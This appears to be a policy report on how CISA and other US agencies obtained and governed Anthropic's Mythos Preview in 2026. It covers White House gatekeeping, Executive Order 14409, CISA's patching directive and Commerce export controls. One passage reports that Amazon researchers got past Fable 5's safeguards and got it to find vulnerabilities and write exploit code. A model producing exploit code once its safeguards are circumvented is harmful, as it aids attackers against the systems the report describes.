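White House control explains why the Treasury and CISA were both waiting in late April despite their very different political standing. It also explains the two clearest exceptions, since the NSA falls outside civilian technology policy and CAISI tests new models whether or not anyone else in government uses them.

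The timing fits too, since the White House's attitude changed between April and June, while CISA's leadership and the state of the litigation did not. A White House official told Kelley in June that access was "imminent", which suggests people there were involved in the decision or at least following it closely.

Agency technology leaders gave similar accounts. One source told Kelley and DiMolfetta of a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic, but another said ONCD had lobbied for broader access in some cases.

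Even if the White House controlled access to Mythos, it was not necessarily trying to prevent it. Axios named Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies in April. CISA may have waited because the negotiations took a long time, and no public source has described a specific refusal. NASA remains a problem for this explanation. If it really was deploying Mythos in April, either the White House made an exception or a civilian agency could obtain the model without White House approval.

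The dispute with Anthropic and CISA's loss of influence probably contributed to the delay by slowing the White House. Officials who had called the company a security risk needed a way to reverse themselves before they could recommend its model, and CISA could not hurry them.

### Did CISA ask for the model?

It is unclear whether CISA requested Mythos Preview in April. Politico reported that staff from at least two large agencies had asked Anthropic for access despite the president's order, but Gizmodo's summary of the report does not name them. CyberScoop identified only the Treasury as having asked. It wrote that CISA "has not been granted access", which could imply an unsuccessful request, while Axios's description of the agency "not moving more swiftly" could imply that it was slow to ask.

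If CISA did not ask for access until May, its depleted staff and lack of an AI officer look like more important causes of the delay. If it asked in early April and heard nothing for weeks, the responsibility lies with the White House or Anthropic.

Anthropic selected the members of Project Glasswing and could also have offered CISA a place at the launch, when Lin's injunction was already in force. The company declined to comment on Axios's April report, so its reasons are unknown. It may have preferred not to deal with individual civilian agencies while it tried to repair its relationship with the White House. Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, on 17 April, and Anthropic described their discussions about working together on Mythos as "productive and constructive".

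## What guidance was missing?

CISA received Mythos Preview while technology chiefs across the civilian government were complaining that the White House had told them little about the model. Kelley and DiMolfetta reported the complaints on 10 June 2026, citing five anonymous sources. A week later, DiMolfetta wrote in Defense One that CISA's lack of clear parameters resembled what those sources had described.

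### The complaints from agency CIOs

Some CIOs complained that nobody had told them how to use Mythos to look for flaws in their networks. Others wanted to know why they could not get the model. Kelley and DiMolfetta did not name any agency or estimate how many CIOs raised either concern.

The two problems need different remedies. A CIO without the model needs a decision from whoever controls access, while one who has it, or expects to get it soon, needs to know which systems to scan and what to do with the results. Giving every agency an account would have ended the complaints about access but made the lack of instructions more pressing. CISA was in roughly that position by mid-June.

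The article attributes specific remarks to only four of the five people. One of them made the harshest claims. Another said "Nobody briefed us", which suggests that this person works for the government. A third had spoken with at least three federal CIOs and passed on their concerns. The fourth was more sympathetic to the White House.

While they waited, the CIOs were working with companies on improvements that don't require Mythos. According to the person who had spoken with several of them, they were trying to install patches faster, hear about new flaws sooner and automate more of their repairs.

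### ONCD as gatekeeper

#### The allegations

One of the five people described "tremendous frustration" with ONCD. By this account, the office had largely prevented agencies' technology leaders from making their own decisions about AI models. It had imposed the "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and told agencies almost nothing, while spending much of its effort on talking to industry about AI policy. CIOs therefore watched private companies use models that the CIOs themselves could not use.

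Other reporting supports the claim about industry. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* described two meetings that ONCD hosted in one week in late April, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. But such meetings are part of the office's job and do not prove that it neglected agencies.

Agencies also had reason to expect news from ONCD. OMB's 14 April email said both offices would keep them informed, Nextgov/FCW reported at the time. Eight weeks later, one of the five people complained of "zero communication on the topic from ONCD".

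The evidence for a general prohibition is weaker. Only one person used the phrase, and the article cites no document. That person may have been describing the lasting effect of the president's February order to stop using Anthropic's products, rather than a new rule from ONCD. Defense One republished the article as *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* and added an editor's note about that order and the court ruling against it. A prohibition based on the order would have been hard to reconcile with Judge Lin's injunction. ONCD could have had other reasons to make agencies wait, such as the safeguards Barbaccia had mentioned in April.

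#### The other side

The fourth person said that CIOs had different concerns. Some wanted Mythos more than others, depending partly on how well developed their security programmes were, and none could treat access as a "magical silver bullet". This person accepted that agencies might see ONCD as an obstacle, but said it had lobbied for wider access to frontier models in some cases. ONCD did not respond to a request for comment, so its only defender in the article is anonymous. Anthropic declined to comment.

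These accounts are compatible. ONCD could have pressed for some agencies to get the model while telling others to wait, and a CIO who was told to wait might not have known about the lobbying.

Two sources told Axios that the office was also discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI before federal, state and local governments deployed it. They described the framework as fairly far along, and one said it predated the release of Mythos. Such testing could have shown a CIO whether a model was safe to adopt, but not necessarily which networks to scan with it.

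#### How an office with little legal power could block agencies

ONCD has no statutory power to forbid an agency from using a tool, so its control over access must have rested on influence. Axios reported in April that the administration had been giving the national cyber director more say over policy. If the White House told a CIO "not yet," the CIO had little to gain from asking for the legal basis.

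Yet Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, doubted that ONCD was driving the administration's response to Mythos either. He cited a Politico report that Bessent had pushed for an executive order partly because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Neither man knew in advance that Trump would call off a planned signing in May.

Frazier attributed part of the problem to the office's design. He quoted John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who had argued that a national cyber director's effectiveness depends on having the president's confidence. He also noted that the office had only 85 full-time positions, that Trump proposed to cut its budget by $3 million, and that Cairncross had told senators he had no technical background in cybersecurity.

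Frazier published his article eight days before the Nextgov/FCW investigation, so he did not base his criticism on it. If both are right, ONCD had enough standing to make agencies wait but not enough to answer them promptly.

#### Departures from the office

ONCD was also losing the people who would probably have written any guidance. In late May, Nextgov/FCW's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* (2026) reported that Alexandra Seymour, the second most senior official on ONCD's policy staff, was expected to leave within a week. Thomas Lind, who headed the policy staff, left around the same time.

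Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026) reported that morale at the office had declined significantly. Its sources attributed this partly to concerns in government and industry about how ONCD was handling AI and cybersecurity under Cairncross. The article did not say that Lind or Seymour had left for that reason.

Lind was replaced by Steve Casapulla, who had led CISA's Infrastructure Security Division and moved to ONCD on temporary assignment as assistant national cyber director for policy. He would have known what CISA needed from the White House, which may have helped the agency. But his move left CISA without a senior manager and led to a series of leadership changes there just as the agency was trying to rebuild.

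### Anthropic's briefings for CIOs

Anthropic gave agencies some of the information that ONCD had not provided. According to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026), the company briefed federal CIOs on 7 and 8 May. The sessions covered various subjects but concentrated on defending systems against attackers who use advanced models such as Mythos Preview. Later that month, Anthropic executives briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee on the model's ability to find flaws.

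The person who said "Nobody briefed us" about Mythos was complaining about ONCD and may not have attended Anthropic's sessions. Published accounts do not list the agencies that attended, so it is unclear whether CISA did.

The briefings could not replace government guidance. Anthropic could explain what the model did and how attackers might use something similar, but it could not tell a CIO whether the White House approved of using the model or who had authority to scan a particular network. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, so CIOs had reason to want an independent government assessment.

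### The proposal for CISA to coordinate scans

The day after the investigation appeared, Kelley reported the proposal to make CISA the hub for Mythos scans. Her article refers to CISA coordinating scans, which could mean that each agency would run the model on its own systems under a common plan, but it also says that CISA would scan other agencies' networks itself.

If CISA did the scanning, the CIOs who wanted Mythos would receive a list of flaws but no access to the model. Agencies with weak security programmes might prefer this, since they would not need specialists to run it. An agency with a strong security team might see it as another way of denying it access.

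A central programme has practical advantages. Agencies use much of the same commercial software, so one team could save them from finding the same flaw dozens of times. Fewer people would have access to a powerful model, and CISA already scans agencies' internet-facing systems.

The proposal also raises questions of authority. When an agency scans its own systems, its CIO decides what to examine, accepts the risk that a test will disrupt a service, receives the results and arranges the repairs. Under the proposal, CISA could choose the targets while another agency bore the risk. CISA might learn of a serious weakness before the system's owner did. The owner would then have to find the staff and money to fix it, unless CISA offered help.

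The law settles only some of these questions. A single search with Mythos would probably count as hunting, which CISA may do without permission. A permanent scanning service looks more like operating a tool for the agency, which requires a request. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about when one becomes the other.

The kind of scan also matters, because examining the parts of a system that anyone can reach over the internet is less intrusive than reading its source code or searching its internal network. Kelley's sources mentioned public-facing vulnerabilities "and other security flaws", which could include all three. In July, Reuters reported that CISA was using Mythos on repositories of government source code. Reuters did not say whether the White House had adopted the proposal or what rules applied to the work.

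### What usage rules would have to settle

No published account lists the parameters that the US official had in mind. CISA was already subject to general requirements for federal AI. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) summarises an OMB memo that requires agencies to adopt an AI strategy, manage the risks of high-impact uses and appoint a chief AI officer. OMB issued the memo in April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Other public documents and officials' remarks show what more specific rules would need to cover.

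#### Whose systems, and with whose consent?

The law rules out national security systems, but the boundary of the remaining civilian systems is not entirely clear. Nick Polk, OMB's branch director for federal cybersecurity, said in July that many agencies were still trying to account for every component, device and outside service on their networks. MeriTalk's *OMB Says Compliance Still Slows AI Cyber Deployment* reported that he included "shadow IT", systems that staff use without the technology department's approval. An instruction to scan everything an agency uses could therefore lead CISA into a contractor's system that the agency had forgotten about.

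Rules on consent would have to cover when CISA may rely on its hunting power and when it must wait for a request. They would also have to cover code that the government uses but does not own, because a contractor may have limited who can read it. CISA would normally need an invitation outside the federal government. This matters because Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register (2026), contemplates access to advanced models for state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals.

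#### Who checks the findings?

An AI model can report a flaw that does not exist or that no attacker could reach, so someone has to confirm the finding before anyone changes a live system. CISA's specialists may understand the model better, but staff at the affected agency know which systems their agency depends on and what else a repair might break.

Nick Marinos, who oversees technology and cybersecurity work at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, argued in November that people must stay involved. According to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*, he warned that automated systems working from inaccurate or incomplete data could make bad decisions and create new vulnerabilities. He was speaking about AI in cybersecurity generally, but the same risk would arise if an agency let a model both find and repair a flaw.

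#### Who is told?

Since July, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse has supplied part of the answer for flaws in commercial and open-source software. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a guide for companies, explains that the clearinghouse checks reports of flaws found with AI, removes duplicates and helps participants avoid repeating each other's scans. It notifies software developers through VINCE, a platform CISA already used for disclosures, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs.

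Software that an agency wrote for itself is harder to fit into this system because there may be no outside developer to notify. CISA would need to know whether to tell only the agency's CIO or also OMB and other agencies that had copied the code.

It is also unclear whether intelligence agencies may see a flaw before it is fixed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the NSA among the bodies that the executive order told to form the clearinghouse. The NSA is an intelligence agency and could have a use for an unpatched flaw. For companies, Mondaq described questions of liability and confidentiality as still developing.

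#### How are code and findings protected?

Scanning source code with a company's AI model may mean sending the code to that company's computers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has written rules for this kind of risk. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* reported that, from 19 October, contractors whose language models process government data may not train models on it, use it for advertising or sell it. They must also encrypt the data in transit and keep logs that auditors can inspect.

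These terms would address several worries about giving Anthropic government code. But they took effect four months after CISA reportedly received Mythos Preview, and they appear in GSA's purchasing rules, so it is unclear whether they apply to CISA's arrangement with Anthropic. They also concern how a contractor handles data, so CISA would need separate rules on which of its own employees could see a list of unpatched flaws, where they could store it and when they should delete it.

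### Guidance from July to December 2026

As far as public reporting shows, neither ONCD nor OMB had published instructions for using Mythos by early December 2026. That is only weak evidence that CISA never received any, because officials would have good reason to keep quiet about how the government searches its own systems for flaws. OMB's April email became public because Bloomberg obtained it.

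Officials' public comments suggest that agencies were still working out the general rules. On 28 July, Polk said OMB was trying to remove compliance requirements that kept agencies from getting advanced tools quickly enough. The CIOs had complained in June about a different problem, a lack of new instructions. An agency could have both problems if the usual approval process was slow and nobody had explained how it applied to Mythos.

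In August, Brannum said Agriculture Department staff were asking how they could use Mythos and how to protect it, even as their pilot began. He told the audience that an AI agent, a model that can act on its own, should not have access to everything, MeriTalk reported. His comments suggest that the department was setting at least some of its own limits.

The nearest thing to new central guidance came in October, when Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer at OMB, announced that a council of agency security chiefs had formed a working group on AI security governance. MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* quoted him as saying that agencies needed a framework to govern AI systems and make faster decisions. The group was to develop repeatable approaches to managing systems, human oversight and decisions about risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy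 Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026).

This work could eventually help settle who checks a model's findings. But Duffy announced a group, not a finished set of rules, and neither account of his remarks mentions Mythos, one agency scanning another, or how to handle unpatched flaws.

CISA's place in later White House policy is also uncertain. On 2 November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the administration had left the agency out of a new AI group. Experts told him the omission could make it harder for the group to work with critical infrastructure operators.

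On 19 November, officials announced that Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, would replace Cairncross as head of ONCD. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, cites a person familiar with the decision who said that Trump had supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job. Davies has held the same kind of post as the officials who complained about ONCD in June, although her department has its own rules and its own dispute with Anthropic.

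Congress may need to answer some of the questions about authority. Marinos suggested that lawmakers revisit the Federal Information Security Modernization Act in 2027 because of the cyber risks AI creates. That law is the source of the Title 44 provisions on civilian networks.

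## Did the June executive order and CISA's directive fill the gap?

The order and the directive only partly filled the gap. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump told officials who should get access to advanced AI models. In Binding Operational Directive 26-04 of 10 June, CISA told civilian agencies how quickly to fix known flaws. Neither document contains rules for how CISA itself may use a model such as Mythos Preview.

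The executive order and CISA's directive were both public by 17 June, when Defense One reported a US official's statement that ONCD had not set clear parameters for CISA. The official apparently did not think the two documents had provided those parameters.

### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) takes up less than three pages in the Federal Register. Section 2 of the order covers defending existing computer systems, and section 3 covers releasing new AI models. Trump gave CISA work under both sections.

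#### Section 2(c): directives and access to models

Trump gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, 30 days to release binding operational directives and other guidance. That made the deadline 2 July. CISA had to consult OMB, the national security adviser and the National Cyber Director. The guidance had three purposes:

- to speed up and prioritise the defence of civilian federal systems
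- to establish or expand federal programmes and services that improve defensive tools using AI
- to help agencies, state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate"

A covered frontier model is an AI model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets through classified testing.

The clause on access comes closest to addressing the agency CIOs' complaints about ONCD. Eight days before Nextgov/FCW published those complaints, the president had told CISA to help agencies get advanced models. A CIO who still felt bound by the president's February order to stop using Anthropic's products could take this as a sign that White House policy had changed. But the June order does not mention Anthropic or withdraw the February order, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets officials decide that an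 agency should go without.

CISA's guidance on access to covered frontier models was due on 2 July, but officials had until 1 August to work out which models were covered. A CIO reading the order in June could not have known whether Mythos Preview would be covered.

CISA's job under this clause is to help other organisations. The clause can also support CISA's own access, because CISA is an agency too, but it doesn't include instructions for using a model once CISA has one.

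#### Section 2(d): the clearinghouse

Trump also gave officials 30 days to form the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. It was to coordinate scans, confirm flaws, look for vulnerabilities itself and organise repairs. Companies could choose whether to join.

The Treasury leads this work. The sentence assigning it is worded so loosely that lawyers could read it as making CISA either a co-founder of the clearinghouse or only a body that the Treasury must consult. This is the only clause in which Trump told officials to look for vulnerabilities, and it does not mention covered frontier models or any other tool for the search.

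The rest of the order gave CISA little help with its shortage of staff and money. OMB had to find out whether existing grants could support applicants developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities, and the government's personnel office had to expand a hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists. The order provided no new funding and did not change CISA's legal authority over other agencies.

#### Section 3: classified testing and early access

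Section 3 assigned two jobs to the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA), and gave them 60 days. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) calculates the deadline as 1 August.

One job was to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models meet that threshold after consulting CISA's director and several others, so CISA can only argue that a model should be covered.

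The other job was to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. Under it, a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) noted that the order provides no criteria for choosing those partners.

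The order mentions requirements on how the government uses a model only once, in the early-access clause. The clause lists "use" alongside confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, so the word most naturally refers to protecting the developer's unreleased product rather than limiting which networks an agency may search.

The early-access period could not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners had been using since April. If the framework had existed earlier and Anthropic had joined, the government could have had the model from about 8 March, three months before CISA reportedly received it. CISA still might not have benefited, because the order refers to access for "the Federal Government" and does not guarantee it to any particular agency. CAISI had tested Mythos Preview early, but CISA did not get access as a result.

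#### From 90 days to 30

The draft that Trump declined to sign in May would have given the government 90 days of early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Mondaq called the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version and saw it as a compromise between officials concerned about national security and those opposed to regulation.

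David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, called the shorter period a "game changer". According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he wrote that companies could now comply without delaying releases, and that government lawyers had told him the 30 days were calendar days. He also said the framework should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", which would exclude minor updates.

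The shorter review hurts defenders if federal security teams can use a new model during it, because they now have one month instead of three to find and repair flaws before anyone else receives the model. The order does not make clear whether they can use the model that way or only test it.

#### Is the framework really voluntary?

Trump specified that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing an AI model. Adam Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that companies nevertheless have little choice. He cited the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's newest models on 12 June. He also noted that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration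 had approved a broad launch of the model.

The OpenAI case is evidence of pressure, but it did not amount to a licence because the company agreed to a request. The export controls support Conner's argument more strongly, although they rested on separate powers. In both cases officials influenced who could use a model before they had finished the framework, as they probably had with Mythos Preview in the spring.

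### Binding Operational Directive 26-04

CISA issued its directive on 10 June, at about the time it reportedly received Mythos Preview. No source has linked the two events.

The directive seems to be CISA's response to the first purpose in section 2(c). AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reported that Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told journalists that it "expedites and prioritizes the cyber defense of civilian federal government information systems", which is nearly the order's wording. CISA had probably drafted most of the directive before Trump signed the order, since eight days is very little time to write rules for more than 100 agencies. MeriTalk reported that Andersen was already describing it at an industry event on 9 June.

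An official wanted agencies to worry less about how many known flaws they had and more about the harm each could do, according to Defense One's *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* (2026). CISA (2026) said in its bulletin that the new directive harmonised and improved two older ones, one on internet-facing systems and one on flaws that attackers were known to have exploited.

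#### The four factors

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases each deadline on four questions:

- Is the affected machine or program publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, its list of flaws that attackers have already used?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would a successful attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every flaw with a CVE ID, an identifier from a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Agencies have to work out exposure themselves because it depends on how they have set up their systems.

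The four answers can combine in 16 ways. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the deadline for each:

| Exposed and exploited? | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, known exploited | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
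| Not exposed, known exploited | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Exposed, not known exploited | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not exposed, not known exploited | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the affected system. Forensic triage is a quick check of whether an attacker has already broken in, which matters because a patch does not remove an intruder.

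Butera told journalists that, as a rule of thumb, agencies must patch a flaw within three days if it has at least three of the four dangerous attributes. Agencies never get more than 14 days to patch a flaw in CISA's catalogue.

#### Two invented flaws

Suppose an agency learns of two flaws that would each give an attacker total control of the affected software. One is in the agency's public permit application website, and the other is in a room-booking program that only staff on its internal network can reach. Nobody is known to have exploited either flaw.

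The flaw in the permit website is exposed, and an attacker could automate an attack that gives total control, so the agency has three days to fix it. The flaw in the booking program isn't exposed, and exploiting it would take manual work at each target. The agency can therefore leave that fix until the next major upgrade, even though a successful attack would do the same kind of damage.

If the agency takes the permit website off the internet, its deadline becomes 60 days. If attackers then exploit the flaw elsewhere and CISA adds it to the catalogue, the deadline returns to three days and the agency must also carry out forensic triage, even if the website is still offline. If CISA adds the booking flaw to the catalogue instead, the agency has 14 days to fix it.

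It makes no difference to these deadlines whether a person, an ordinary scanner or Mythos Preview found the flaws.

#### Can agencies meet the deadlines?

CISA's guidance sets a tight three-day schedule for the most urgent cases, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. An agency should work out within two hours of a catalogue entry whether it needs to investigate. Over the first day it should preserve evidence, install critical patches and begin to contain the affected systems. It should start analysing the evidence on the second day and produce a report by the end of the third. In *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), IANS Research expected most investigations to be searches for known signs of an attack, but advised security teams to prepare for harder cases.

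Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Butera disagreed, saying CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet that deadline. AFCEA reported that CISA had found only about 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities needed patching within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

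Those percentages, which make the directive look manageable, describe the flaws agencies already knew about. If AI models greatly increase the number of known flaws, even 1% could become a heavy workload.

Agencies also had 60 days to update their procedures and 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its matching rules. Agencies were therefore still preparing for the new deadlines during the first six months after CISA reportedly got Mythos Preview.

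### Does either document cover CISA's use of a model?

The best argument that the order and directive fill the gap is that together they could support government-wide scanning with Mythos. Trump told CISA to establish or expand services that improve AI-enabled defensive tools, which could include such a scanning service. CISA's directive requires agencies to keep allowing its Cyber Hygiene scans of their internet-facing systems and to confirm their exposed internet addresses and domain names every quarter. CISA would need much the same information for the central Mythos scans that officials were discussing in June.

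An agency that must allow an established scanning service has not necessarily agreed to tests by an AI model that can also exploit the vulnerabilities it finds. In the directive's background section, CISA mentions AI only as helping attackers move faster. None of the key actions in its June bulletin involves using an AI model, and Inside Privacy and Wiley Rein describe the implementation guidance as being about patching and forensic triage.

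The lack of a rule does not make it unlawful for CISA to use Mythos Preview, because the agency still has its hunting power. But CISA would have to decide the limits of that power itself or ask the White House.

The directive is also a poor fit for zero-days, the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous. Suppose the agency had written the permit website's software itself, and CISA used the model to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it. The flaw might never receive a CVE ID, so CISA's published answers would not cover it. The agency would also have no patch to install within three days.

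Without mentioning Mythos, Wiley Rein wrote that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are exploiting before CISA has added them to its catalogue. CISA told agencies to contact it about special cases in which they would have severe difficulty installing a patch. For a zero-day, officials would still have to decide whether to take the website down, who should write the fix and who else could know about the flaw in the meantime.

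The executive order helps a little to settle who checks a model's findings, because Trump gave the clearinghouse the job of confirming vulnerabilities. It has no specific rules on when CISA needs another agency's consent, whether intelligence agencies may see an unpatched flaw, or how CISA should protect government code it gives to a model. The directive's listed requirements don't cover these subjects either.

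### Did the August framework appear?

The White House said it finished the section 3 framework on time but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official would not say what the final version contained.

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so outsiders had expected to see the framework. The official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Three people familiar with the discussions said only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

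Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. The public still did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. The framework remained unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

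#### What it reportedly contains

People briefed on the 4 August meetings told Axios that the framework applied to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It excluded open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in reviews, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

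The reported security rules come closest to governing agency use. During the 30-day review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could access it and keep detailed logs of who did. These rules would help prevent theft and leaks, but they would not establish whether CISA could use a model on another agency's network. A model confined to a secure test environment might also be difficult to use that way.

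These rules also apply before a model's release to other partners. CISA's difficulty in June was with a model that about 200 organisations could already use. The reported contents don't cover that situation, but the sources described only part of the framework, and the full text may include more on agency use.

CISA should know what the framework contains, because Trump made the agency one of its designers. That puts CISA in a better position than most of the CIOs who complained in June. If the framework includes rules for using models after their release, CISA could have been following them since August without the public knowing.

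The administration's next big AI announcement was an accord on companies' own conduct. Six companies signed the one-page document with the White House on 29 September, promising safety policies, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials met the signatories, including Anthropic, on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the reported commitments concerns how federal agencies use the companies' models.

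## Did the June export order on Mythos 5 affect CISA?

Nothing public shows that the export order changed CISA's access to Mythos Preview. On 12 June 2026, about two days after CISA reportedly received Mythos Preview, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic switched both off for every customer but said its other models would keep running. Five days later, Defense One reported that CISA had Mythos Preview. CISA could have lost access to Mythos 5 if it had already upgraded, but no source has reported that it had.

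### What the order required

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, issued the order in a letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times.

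US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer working in California as well as to a customer in Canada. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom had helped build the models.

The order applied only to foreigners, so Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended access for everyone, including American companies and government agencies.

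Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may not restrict. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

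The order's target and method were both new. The department had tried to control a model's weights, the numbers a developer sets through training, but not access to a finished model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also advised that using software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown noted that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

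### The security concern

Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in the letter beyond the laws he cited, but Reuters reported that he pointed to the risk of Chinese or Russian military intelligence exploiting the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). The two accounts are consistent if he named a general danger but gave no evidence about these models.

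Most press accounts trace the order to Amazon. Its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on 12 June, PBS News reported. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm Jassy's role when a House committee questioned him. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026).

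Anthropic thought the finding was minor, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating an exploit. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the order, considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

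The Amazon report does not readily explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well. Anthropic had lifted that model's cybersecurity safeguards and offered it only to vetted organisations, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave those users nothing new.

A second reported concern fits Mythos 5 better. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributed the restrictions to concern that a group linked to China had accessed the model. Neither article makes clear which version of Mythos was involved. If it was Mythos Preview, an order limited to Mythos 5 would not have ended the group's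 access.

### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued for the next two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. This meant Anthropic could reconnect an approved organisation without checking each user's nationality. Semafor reported that the annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies.

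Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

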